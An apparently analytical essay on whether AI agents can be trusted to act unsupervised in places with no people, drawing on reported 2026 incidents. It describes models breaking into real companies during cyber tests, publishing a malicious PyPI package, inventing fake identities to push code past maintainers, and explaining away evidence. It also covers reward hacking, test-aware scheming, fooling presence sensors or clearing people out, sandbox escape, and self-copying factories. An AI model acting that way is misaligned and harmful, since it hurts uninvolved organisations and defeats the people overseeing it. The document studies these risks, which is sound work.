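Distance contains matter better than it contains information. A microbe on the Moon can't reach the Earth unless something carries it, so a biologist and a former Pentagon strategist want NASA to build a containment laboratory there, according to Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs*. Scientific American notes that laboratories off the Earth would be very expensive and would lack the large, heavy instruments needed to get the most out of the samples. Distance also stops helping once something has to come back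 to Earth, as it did when the Apollo quarantine failed at splashdown.

A radio signal from the Moon reaches the Earth in 1.3 seconds, so an agent there with a working link could attack a company's computers almost as easily as one in the next room. Distance would still make it much harder for the agent to send machines or materials to the Earth, and people might have days to notice them coming. The orbital data centres that companies are planning would do little to prevent digital attacks by agents inside them, because the centres would have to exchange data with customers on the ground.

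## Knowing whether anyone is there

A data centre in orbit has nobody on board, but its customers connect to it by radio. An operator has to decide whether people connected remotely count as present before checking whether anyone is there.

### Four meanings of "present"

A person might count as present in any of four senses:

- *Bodily presence* means that the person is inside the boundary.
- *Physical reach* means that a machine, an explosion or something else physical inside the boundary could hurt the person.
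- *Network reach* means that the agent can affect the person, or their computers, through a connection.
- *Dependence* means that the person would suffer if something inside failed or changed.

Suppose a technician in Aberdeen supervises an agent that repairs pipes on the seabed 300 kilometres away. The agent can't touch her, but it could send her a false picture or talk her into a bad decision, so she is within network reach. If the rule counted her as present, the agent could never act while she was watching. The operator would have to exempt supervisors, and then the rule wouldn't protect them.

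Suppose the operator clears an area of sea 20 kilometres across and checks it by satellite once an hour. A ship travelling at 15 knots, or about 28 kilometres per hour, could cross the whole area between two pictures. The crew are inside the area only after the ship crosses its boundary, but the danger may extend further out. If the agent's machinery takes half an hour to shut down safely, the operator has to spot the ship at least 14 kilometres before it comes within the machinery's physical reach.

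A volunteer who maintains free software that the agent uses is harder to classify. If the sandbox holds a fixed copy of her program and the agent can send nothing out, the agent can't affect her. If the agent can send her bug reports, she is within network reach. If it can publish a new version of her program, everyone who installs that version is within reach too. Whether she is present depends entirely on the agent's permissions, though she may never have heard of it.

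Sensors can show whether people are inside an environment and, with enough warning, whether anyone is within physical reach. To know whether anyone can be reached over a network, the operator needs a complete list of connections. To know whether anyone depends on what is inside, the operator has to identify everyone who relies on it, which for a factory includes its future customers. For example, if a hospital keeps its records on a server in an empty hall, its patients depend on what is in the hall, but no camera there could detect them.

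For an agent that works through software, it matters most whether the agent can reach people over a network and whether people depend on the systems it can affect. These are also the hardest things to check. People depend on nearly every useful environment, even though almost all servers have no one physically present. Physical presence is therefore the easiest to rule out, but ruling it out gives people the least protection from a software agent.

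### When the detector is wrong

A presence detector gives a *false negative* when it reports that an occupied place is empty. A common type of motion sensor detects the change in heat when a warm body moves across its view, so office lights sometimes turn off while someone sits reading. The same sensor may miss a worker who has fainted behind a machine. Other detectors miss people for different reasons. A pallet can block a camera, and a system that counts entry badges misses anyone who follows a colleague through the door.

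Suppose a detector checks a factory floor every hour and misses people in 1 per cent of the checks made while someone is there. If people are present for eight hours a day, it will make 2,920 such checks a year and miss someone about 29 times. At a remote site where people spend only nine hours a year, the same detector will miss someone about once in 11 years. Misses are therefore more frequent at sites where people are often present, which are also the sites where the operator most needs the detector.

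A second detector with the same error rate would reduce the factory's misses to about one every three and a half years, if the two detectors made their errors independently. Two motion sensors wouldn't be independent, because both can miss the same unconscious worker. A motion sensor and a count of people at the door would be a better pair.

An operator can also make a detector more sensitive, but this usually causes more *false positives*, or reports of a person in an empty place. If that happened in 5 per cent of the hourly checks on the empty factory, the agent would have to stop needlessly about 290 times a year. Each stop costs money, so the manager has a reason to turn the sensitivity back down or bypass the detector.

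The controller should treat a room as occupied when its sensor breaks, because it can't distinguish an empty room from a broken sensor if neither produces a signal. A person also inspects a robot cell before the machine restarts.

None of this equipment detects a person at the other end of a network. An operator can test whether a sandbox has an outside connection by trying to reach known addresses from inside it, but the test covers only the routes somebody thought to try.

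### Closed tests that were open

People who think an environment has no internet connection are unlikely to check whether it reaches anyone. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test environments, supplied by Irregular, an independent testing company, had internet access by mistake. The models therefore didn't have to break out, whereas OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.

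Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had entered the systems of one of three organisations. Each task was to find a hidden flag in a fictional scenario. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that this was false. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

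In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model eventually recognised that the company was real, but this never led it to stop the attack. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which automatically tests new packages. The scanner leaked credentials that the model used to get further into the company's systems. The model had not targeted this company and had no information about it when it published the package, so even a careful check of the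 intended target would not have protected the company.

In the remaining run, an internal research model that could no longer reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Raftari recounts that news of a fourth incident, dating from January, came on 9 September. In a reassessment published that month, Anthropic explains that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which staff found in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. In one of the missed runs, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

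Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had entered one other company's systems. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and promised a full account once it had all the facts. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* cites an earlier news report that the model also altered the other company's internal environment. Meta didn't explain in its initial statement what the model had taken its target to be.

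Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes a fictional target that had the same name as a real company. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It mistook the three websites for part of the test, according to *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test* in The Free Press Journal.

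Google says Gemini stopped each time it recognised that it had reached a real company. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google also said the intrusions did no harm and that it did not consider them an example of misalignment. Outsiders can't easily check these claims. Raftari found no public technical report from Google and no public information about which companies Gemini entered or what data it accessed.

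Irregular said the incidents reflected the same problem with its test environments and that Meta's case involved no escape from a sandbox. A source told Sabin the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. If so, each side could have assumed the other had made sure the connection was closed. In the Harvard Gazette, Mickens calls the explanations from OpenAI and Anthropic plausible but says the public doesn't know enough to verify them fully.

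### Evidence that the models explained away

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed what they had been told about the simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning. It now attributes the attacks partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, but still says proper isolation would have prevented them.

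Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was online. It wrote that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". One step later it noted that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong, then decided the internet was probably simulated. It failed to recognise the genuine organisations that certified its connections, and it treated the date, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the environment.

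To test how well the model could judge this evidence, researchers at Anthropic showed each result from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgement in only 1 per cent of its steps. Some of this gap is reasonable, because the original model had been told it was in a simulation and the copies had not.

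In a further experiment, the researchers replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45 per cent of replays, much as before. When a message stated outright that the server was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original way of uploading the package, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

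Reminders about the limits of the task soon lost their effect. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when a reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three steps earlier.

Replays also make the research model's decision to stop look less reassuring. In replays that started from the point where it recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time. It might still have stopped later, but Anthropic doesn't know how likely that was.

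These results are limited because Anthropic investigated its own models and relied heavily on other AI models to classify the answers. But they give an operator little reason to let an agent decide for itself whether anyone is there, even when the agent can recognise the evidence.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to verify a sandbox's isolation before every evaluation. Testers should first have the model try to escape under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. They should also write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access. The instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open and the model does have access.

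### A reason to change the answer

Mythos 5 could carry on with its task once it concluded that the internet was simulated. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and the case did not involve a presence sensor. But a rule that lets an agent act only when no one is present gives it a similar incentive to conclude that no one is there. A capable agent might then not only misread the evidence but also tamper with the sensor's reports.

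In a simple example, an agent gains 100 units of money, or of any other measure of progress towards its goal, for each hour it acts. It must wait while people are present, which is 8 hours in every 24. It can make the zone read as empty all day by giving up 50 units.

| The agent's choice | Hours acting | Earned by acting | Cost of interfering | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until people leave | 16 | 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 |
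| Make the zone read as empty | 24 | 2,400 | 50 | 2,350 |

The agent gains 750 a day by interfering. The rule creates this incentive, since without the rule the agent would earn 2,400 and have no reason to touch the sensor. The agent only needs to value what it can achieve in the extra eight hours, even if it doesn't dislike people or value freedom for its own sake.

The agent is better off interfering whenever it would give up less than the 800 that it loses by waiting. If people came for only 20 minutes a day, the agent would lose about 33 a day by waiting, so it would be worse off giving up 50 a day to interfere. But if it could alter the sensor permanently by giving up 50 once, it would be better off by the second day.

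The operator could threaten a penalty. If the operator had a 10 per cent chance of catching the agent each day, the penalty would have to exceed 7,500 to outweigh a gain of 750. The agent would also have to care about the penalty.

Even a sensor that no one can fool doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can empty the zone by removing the people. It could set off the fire alarm, turn down the heating until everyone goes home, or persuade a manager to cancel the night shift. At worst, it could injure people so that they don't come back. The sensor would then correctly report an empty zone, and the agent would be following the rule.

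Some ways of removing people are welcome. If the agent helps the cleaners finish two hours early, it earns an extra 200 and they get home sooner. But it would earn the same amount by clearing them out for two hours with a false fire alarm. An agent that helps plan the site could also gain hours by drawing the zone's edge so that workers stand just outside it, still within physical reach.

The calculation shows only that the rule creates the wrong incentive. Whether a particular agent would act on it depends on what it values, whether it notices the opportunity, and how strongly its training discourages interference.

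### Removing the incentive

The most obvious remedy is to let someone else control the permission. The operator could put the sensor and switch on equipment the agent can't access, and have a person or a separate system decide when the agent may act. This makes interference harder. If the agent lost 5,000 by tampering instead of 50, it would no longer gain from tampering for a single day, but a permanent change to the sensor would still make up the loss within a week.

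The agent could also influence whoever gives the permission. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The company's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this behaviour reliably. Whoever controls the permission should therefore have evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Even if they have it, the agent could gain by getting people to leave.

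Another remedy is to reward the agent equally for acting and waiting. At 100 an hour, it would receive 2,400 a day if it waited and 2,350 if it interfered with the sensor, so it would have no reason to interfere, but also no reason to work. The operator could make the reward slightly higher for acting than for waiting. If interfering meant a loss of 50 a day, the agent would still be better off waiting as long as the difference was below 6.25 an hour. If a single loss of 50 rigged the sensor for a year, the difference would have to be below about 0.02 an hour, which would give the agent little incentive to work.

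Rewarding the agent more for waiting would create the opposite problem, because it would gain by keeping people in the zone. A fixed allowance avoids some of these difficulties. The operator could give the agent 16 hours of action a day, add any hours it loses to the next day's allowance, and allow no extra hours when people leave early. The agent would then get no extra time by emptying the zone, although it might still do so if it were trying to finish sooner.

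Anthropic has some evidence that agents stop more readily when they won't be penalised for it. In replays of the research model's run, its researchers added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made it impossible. The model always quit within four steps of finding that its target had gone. When it had the same option while working out whether the internet was real, it quit within ten steps in 40 per cent of replays. This evidence comes from one model in one incident, but such an instruction is easy to add.

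Compensating an agent for standing idle works only if the compensation is something the agent pursues. Developers can choose the rewards in training, but the resulting model may pursue completing the task and place no value on compensation for waiting. In that case, offering compensation does not remove the agent's reason to interfere.

A more ambitious remedy is to make the agent indifferent to whether the sensor reads the zone as occupied. Whenever it does, the agent's scoring of outcomes would add exactly what the agent expected to lose by waiting. The agent would then value both readings equally, so it would have no reason to fool the sensor or remove people to change the reading.

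Nobody knows how to reliably train this disposition into a capable agent. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause, although more alignment training reduced the bias in a separate test. The added score would also have to be accurate, because even a small error in either direction would give the agent a preference again.

An agent that is indifferent to what the sensor reports has no reason to protect the sensor or report its failure. If the sensor's cable blocks a robot arm's shortest path, the agent might cut the cable to save a minute. People or a separate system would have to maintain the sensor, and the agent would still need some other reason not to hurt anyone the sensor missed.

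## Whether an agent's aims depend on where it acts

If a sensor misses someone, the outcome depends partly on what the agent is trying to do. The case for unsupervised agents in empty places assumes that an agent's aims pose no danger while it is confined. That could be true if the agent can't get past the boundary, but boundaries are becoming harder to rely on. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the research systems of a hardened simulated company in every run they completed, while an older model failed every time. Nobody was defending the network, so a guarded boundary might hold up better. If the boundary can't be trusted, the agent's aims have to be harmless, at least while it is in the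 empty place.

### A change of options

Suppose a mining agent wants only to extract as much metal as possible. Near a town, it can extract 100 tonnes a day by digging in open fields, or 120 by digging under people's houses, so it digs under the houses. On an asteroid, it digs wherever the ore is best and harms nobody. Its owner could watch it there for ten years without seeing any sign that it would harm people, but it would dig under the houses on its first day back near the town.

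Moving the agent changes which actions are available, but not how the agent ranks them. On this view, a misaligned agent in an empty place is still misaligned and could harm people if it later had the chance, even if it isn't planning to. The mining agent, for example, has nothing against homeowners and may have no plan to return.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that even harmless-looking aims can lead an advanced AI system to do harm. Omohundro's example in the accompanying talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that only wants to play chess. It can't play if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to resist. More computing power would help it play, so it also has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself. Survival and computing power are *instrumental goals* for the robot, which it seeks because they help with its other aims.

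Omohundro also expected intelligent systems to treat barriers as problems to solve. If its makers blocked access to its code, such a system would look for another way to improve itself. If they gave it an aversion to changing its own code, it might build a second program and make the improvements there. An agent confined to an empty building would treat the boundary the same way whenever something outside could help it.

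*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes the argument more general with two claims. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, so a more intelligent agent wouldn't necessarily be kinder. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, including their own survival.

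Bostrom argues that agents with many different final goals would have reason to keep those goals unchanged. An agent that wants to compute digits of pi will probably compute more of them next year if it still wants to. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals to win other agents' trust. But an agent alone in a sealed factory has no one whose trust it could win, so it may have even less reason to change its goals than an agent among people.

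Bostrom also warns against relying on good conduct that merely serves an agent's purposes. An agent whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible might cooperate with people while that produces the most digits, then turn on them once it expects to do better without them. It could turn on them when its confinement ends or when it finds a hole in the boundary.

Omohundro describes the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so developers may be able to counteract them. Bostrom accepts that an agent may have no reason to expand if expanding takes too many resources or if rivals already hold what it wants. Both describe what a sufficiently intelligent agent with definite goals has reason to do, but a real agent might overlook that reason or lack stable goals.

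### Aims that end at the wall

An agent could also have aims that don't extend beyond the environment it is confined to. Aims can be limited in space, time or subject matter. An agent that manages a greenhouse might care only about the temperature in that greenhouse, and only until Friday. An agent that does mathematics might care only about whether a particular statement has a valid proof.

The forum post *AI that doesn't want to get out* combines these limits. The AI is given a week and a fixed volume of space in which to cure AIDS. It is told that nothing outside that space belongs to it, and that it may not go there for matter, energy or knowledge. It must shut down when the week ends. The room where people collect its answer may contain air, the book and a button for starting another session, but no successor AI. The goal is to leave the world as it would have been if the AI had spent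 the week in another universe.

An AI with these goals shouldn't want to leave its environment, unlike an agent that has to be confined by a barrier because it wants to get out. One commenter called it an "Agoraphobic AI" and thought it would be much simpler to design than an AI friendly to people in general.

But an agent may need to affect the outside world even if it values nothing there. Suppose the greenhouse agent has one week and values every hour at the right temperature equally. The electricity company plans maintenance that has a 5 per cent chance of cutting off the greenhouse for 40 hours, so the agent would lose two hours on average. It could stop the maintenance by sending the company a false safety warning. Doing so would lose it only half an hour at the right temperature, so it does better by sending the warning. It would give no weight to the effect on a hospital that depends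 on the same power line.

In Bostrom's much larger example, a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could still use resources from elsewhere to defend the planet and to work out how best to run it.

Limiting how much an agent wants doesn't necessarily help. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep checking that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. If every check halves its remaining doubt, ten checks reduce a 1 per cent chance of error to about 0.001 per cent, and an eleventh still helps slightly. If no other action served its goal better, the agent would keep checking and acquiring equipment for more checks.

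The AI in the forum post, by contrast, must keep everything out if it can. A commenter pointed out that people would try to break into a building containing the first machine intelligence, and another replied that this would be "their funeral". A rule meant to isolate the AI could therefore give it a reason to hurt people who came to the door, or to stop them before they set out.

An agent with only local aims also has no reason to avoid side effects elsewhere, such as pesticide from its greenhouse getting into the stream behind it. The forum post proposes preventing such effects by telling the AI to leave the world unchanged, but this is an aim about the whole world and could itself lead the AI to act outside the building. If a newspaper reported strange noises from the building, the AI might try to suppress the story because it would make the world different from one without the AI.

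Local aims reduce what an agent can gain by getting out. The greenhouse agent can gain at most 168 hours, the length of its week. An agent that cared about every greenhouse forever could gain vastly more from the same escape, so it would put in more effort and take greater risks to get out. A boundary that is hard or risky to cross may therefore stop the first agent but not the second.

Perhaps the most limited aim an agent could have is to be shut down. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers giving an AI system this as its primary goal, with useful work as its secondary goal. The system runs in a weak sandbox inside a much stronger one. Any ability that would worry the operators should be enough for the system to escape the weak sandbox and reach a button that turns it off. For example, the operators could create a public web page and shut the system down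 as soon as it visited. If the system ever gained unrestricted internet access, it would visit the page. Its primary goal would give it a reason to set off an alarm that an agent would normally have a reason to avoid.

Conitzer explains how even the aim of shutting itself down could lead a system to cause trouble outside the sandbox. The system might create other AI systems to make sure it stayed off, or rearrange parts of the world so that its shutdown plan couldn't fail. If training had taught it to complete every objective, it might postpone the shutdown until it had finished its other work. The operators could keep the system completely sealed and read its work only after turning it off, but the work might be designed to trick them into restarting the system outside the sandbox.

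These designs also require developers to give an agent the aims they intend. Conitzer warns that imperfect training may produce a system that appears to pursue the right objective but does so only in the kinds of situations the developers test.

### Models that change with the setting

Current models may not have the kind of fixed aims that Omohundro and Bostrom described. A model can follow a rule in one setting and break it in another, so perhaps it would behave better in an environment without people.

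Models behave differently when they think someone is testing them. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They gave models opportunities to break rules secretly or withhold information, then trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of principles against deception before acting. Across 26 evaluations unlike those used in training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

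However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers made models more aware of being tested, covert actions decreased, and when they made them less aware, covert actions increased. Some of the improvement might therefore have come from the models recognising tests. The scenarios were artificial, and the researchers could study this awareness only when the models expressed it in readable text.

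An environment without people might also make a model suspect it is being tested, but that suspicion wouldn't always make it safer. In Anthropic's incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking real systems after concluding that the internet was simulated. A model may behave better if it thinks someone is judging its honesty, and worse if it thinks nobody real can get hurt.

A model can also carry what it learns in one setting into others. Anthropic reported this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on coding exercises from Anthropic's own training. One way to cheat was to make the testing program exit early and report success.

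The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to reason about harmful goals and cooperate with malicious users, although nobody had trained it to do either. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

An agent that learns to take shortcuts in an empty factory could learn something broader than how to run a factory. Its owner might not notice until later, having assumed that the shortcuts were harmless because no people were there. People could make the same mistake about cheating on a coding exercise, thinking it harms only the score.

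The same study contains evidence that behaviour depends on context. After safety training based on ordinary chats, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in the exercises. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The 12 per cent figure is not an estimate for models in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately taught the model about cheating and chose exercises that allowed it.

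### Real and simulated targets

AISI has tested agents both with the real internet and with a simulated one. In July 2026 it ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks, where each agent had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. It gave the agents real internet access so they could download tools, and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

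| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these actions were part of a sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to add malicious code to a public software project, which it had apparently mistaken for part of the challenge. This was an attempted *supply-chain attack*, which reaches its victims through software they trust. The agent invented a second person to vouch for the code. In a summary of its reasoning reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent planned to time that person's comment so that it would look independent. The agent also emailed the project's maintainers under false names.

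A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But in several cases only human vigilance stood between the agent and success.

AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. Nobody had instructed it to deceive people. OpenAI says the instructions identified the networks agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how agents could use the internet. In some runs, faulty instructions also led agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge by permitted means. This belief doesn't fully explain their behavior, because agents also exceeded their instructions in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

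None of AISI's agents tried to break out of their sandbox, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs and attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how their test was scored. AISI's agents already had internet access, so they had less need to break out. In both cases the agents were pursuing their assigned task or a better score, and the setting determined which methods they could try, as we would expect if location changes an agent's options but not its aims.

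Researchers interpret the incident differently. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, is more concerned that agents from several developers have repeatedly chosen routes their operators didn't authorise.

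Mitchell seems right about where the aim came from, and what AISI describes can be explained without a hidden hatred of people. But the owner of a factory with no people in it also has to give an agent a task. If agents pursue ordinary tasks by unauthorised means, the owner has a problem even when the task is harmless.

AISI can't say how often agents would behave this way elsewhere, because it saw only a few events, under permissive conditions, and the runs weren't fully independent, as some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. It also can't be certain when the agents understood that their targets were real. Less dramatic rule-breaking is more common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests.

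In September AISI published another study, which also simulated the outside world. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that GPT-6 Astra ran in a sandbox without internet access and received a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task. In some runs it then chose a target the test didn't cover, wrote malicious code and created fake identities. It first made harmless contributions and used other invented people to support them, until the reviewer approved the malicious code.

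Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI had again turned off the filters. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

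Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automatic. Under the proposal, no one would be there to refuse, so asking for permission would not make an agent safer.

AISI considers simulation awareness the study's main limitation, because Astra may have noticed that the targets weren't real and behaved differently as a result. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 suggests that such awareness could have encouraged the attacks, while the work by OpenAI and Apollo suggests that it could have discouraged them. AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same attacks outside a simulation.

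OpenAI, by contrast, describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found roughly half as many signs of serious misaligned behaviour in Astra as in Sol. The two results are compatible because everyday programming is very different from a hacking test without filters. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical forum post, notes that less serious flags were almost equally common in both models. The post suggests that training may have suppressed particular behaviours without fixing the underlying misalignment. OpenAI acknowledges that its alignment results are limited by the model's awareness of being evaluated.

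Whether or not the critic is right, Astra did better than Sol in one setting and much worse in the other. This supports the objection that a model's behaviour depends on context, but it doesn't help the proposal much. An owner would need evidence, which none of these studies provides, that empty places make agents behave well and that the agents continue to behave well when circumstances change.

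### Watching in a sealed world first

An owner could try to learn what an agent is like by observing it in a sealed world before letting it into ours. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog account of a talk by David Chalmers, describes his proposal to develop superhuman AI through simulated evolution in a virtual world that people create and monitor. One of his rules was "no red pills", a reference to the film *The Matrix*, in which a red pill wakes people from a simulated world.

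In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) suggests keeping AI systems in a simulated world and giving them access to ours only after people have checked that they are benign. He recognised that a perfectly leakproof simulation would be pointless, because even observing it lets information out. He also thought that a superintelligence that wanted to escape from a virtual world would almost certainly succeed. People would therefore have to check the systems before they became that capable.

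Information also has to stay out of the simulation. Systems that evolved with no knowledge of our world might not suspect that anyone was watching them. Today's models learn from human writing, including writing about AI tests, so they know about the outside world before anyone seals them in. They can learn more once inside. In April 2026 AISI described an agent called OpenClaw that it had put in a sandbox. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, who one of the operators was, and when some of the institute's research had taken place.

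Good behaviour in a sealed world may be very weak evidence that an agent is safe to release, although bad behaviour is a good reason not to release it. Suppose one agent in ten is misaligned and every aligned agent passes a test in the sealed world. If misaligned agents fail 90 per cent of the time, an agent that passes has only about a 1 per cent chance of being misaligned. If misaligned agents usually recognise the test and fail only 5 per cent of the time, the chance is about 9.5 per cent, barely below the original 10 per cent. Repeating the test won't help if the same agents recognise it every time.

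A simulated world does have one advantage over an empty place, because its designers can put simulated people in it. They could give the mining agent a simulated town and see whether it dug under the houses. If it did, they would have found the problem without anyone losing a home. Ten years on an asteroid would show how well the agent mines and whether it looks after its equipment, but not how it treats people in its way.

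## Resources gathered in empty places

After ten years alone on an asteroid, the mining agent would also have a large stock of metal and any machines it had built. What an agent can do to people depends on the resources it holds, wherever it got them. Steel from an asteroid is as strong as steel from Earth, and money an agent earns in an empty data centre buys as much as anyone else's. The case for unsupervised agents depends on the false assumption that nothing an agent gains in an empty place matters outside later.

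Resources help with almost any goal, so many agents would have a reason to gather them. Even a perfectly obedient agent might do so, because its owner may ask it to expand. The resources would give power to whoever later controlled them, whether that was the agent, the owner or a thief.

### A factory that copies itself

A machine that only does its job accumulates resources slowly. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a plan to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon with a 100-ton plant. The plant would need 6,000 years if it made only solar cells. If it first spent ten years copying itself, with the number of plants doubling every year, the resulting 1,024 plants could finish the job in about six more years.

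If a 100-tonne factory builds one complete copy of itself each year, and every copy does the same, their total mass doubles every year. It reaches about 102,000 tonnes after ten years and 105 million after twenty. An inspector who came at ten years would find less than 0.1 per cent of the twenty-year mass and might see little to worry about.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents a design for such a factory from a 1980 NASA summer study. A 100-ton "seed" lands on the Moon and unfolds into a disc 120 metres across. Paving robots melt the soil into slabs with focused sunlight, and mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the site. One section extracts chemical elements from the soil, another turns them into parts, and a third assembles the parts into machines. A canopy of solar cells supplies the power.

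The seed needs one working year to unpack and another to make its first copy. The study allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because the factory runs on sunlight and the Moon's surface is dark half the time. Growth is faster if all the existing factories build each new one together, because the new factory can then start work sooner.

| Calendar years | Doubling every year | NASA design, each factory copies itself | NASA design, factories cooperate |
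|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102,400 tonnes | 1,600 tonnes | 8,300 tonnes |
| 20 | 105 million tonnes | 51,200 tonnes | 1.2 million tonnes |
| 30 | 107 billion tonnes | 1.6 million tonnes | 184 million tonnes |

The NASA design would grow much more slowly than something that doubles every year, but slower growth only delays the point at which the factories become very large. Even without cooperation, they would reach 105 million tonnes after 42 years. They would run out of room on the Moon after about 65 years, since Freitas and Gilbreath calculate that three billion seeds would cover its surface.

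*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) applies the same arithmetic to a hypothetical project that takes Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A tenth of the energy is used to launch material into space, where machines turn half of it into more collectors, which beam energy back to the mine. Each batch takes five years to process and put in place. On these assumptions, Mercury is completely dismantled in 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years.

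Armstrong and Sandberg ask what known physics allows, not what will happen, and they assume only that people could plausibly have AI and self-copying machines within the next few millennia. Their calculation is still useful here because it shows that starting size matters little. If growth is exponential, a seed a thousand times smaller needs only about ten more doublings to reach the same size.

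### Turning mass into a weapon

Factories on the Moon can't hurt anyone on the Earth by being there, but material from the Moon or an asteroid can. The energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed. A billion kilograms arriving at 20 kilometres per second, a fairly typical speed for an asteroid, would carry

½ × 10⁹ × (2 × 10⁴)² = 2 × 10¹⁷ joules.

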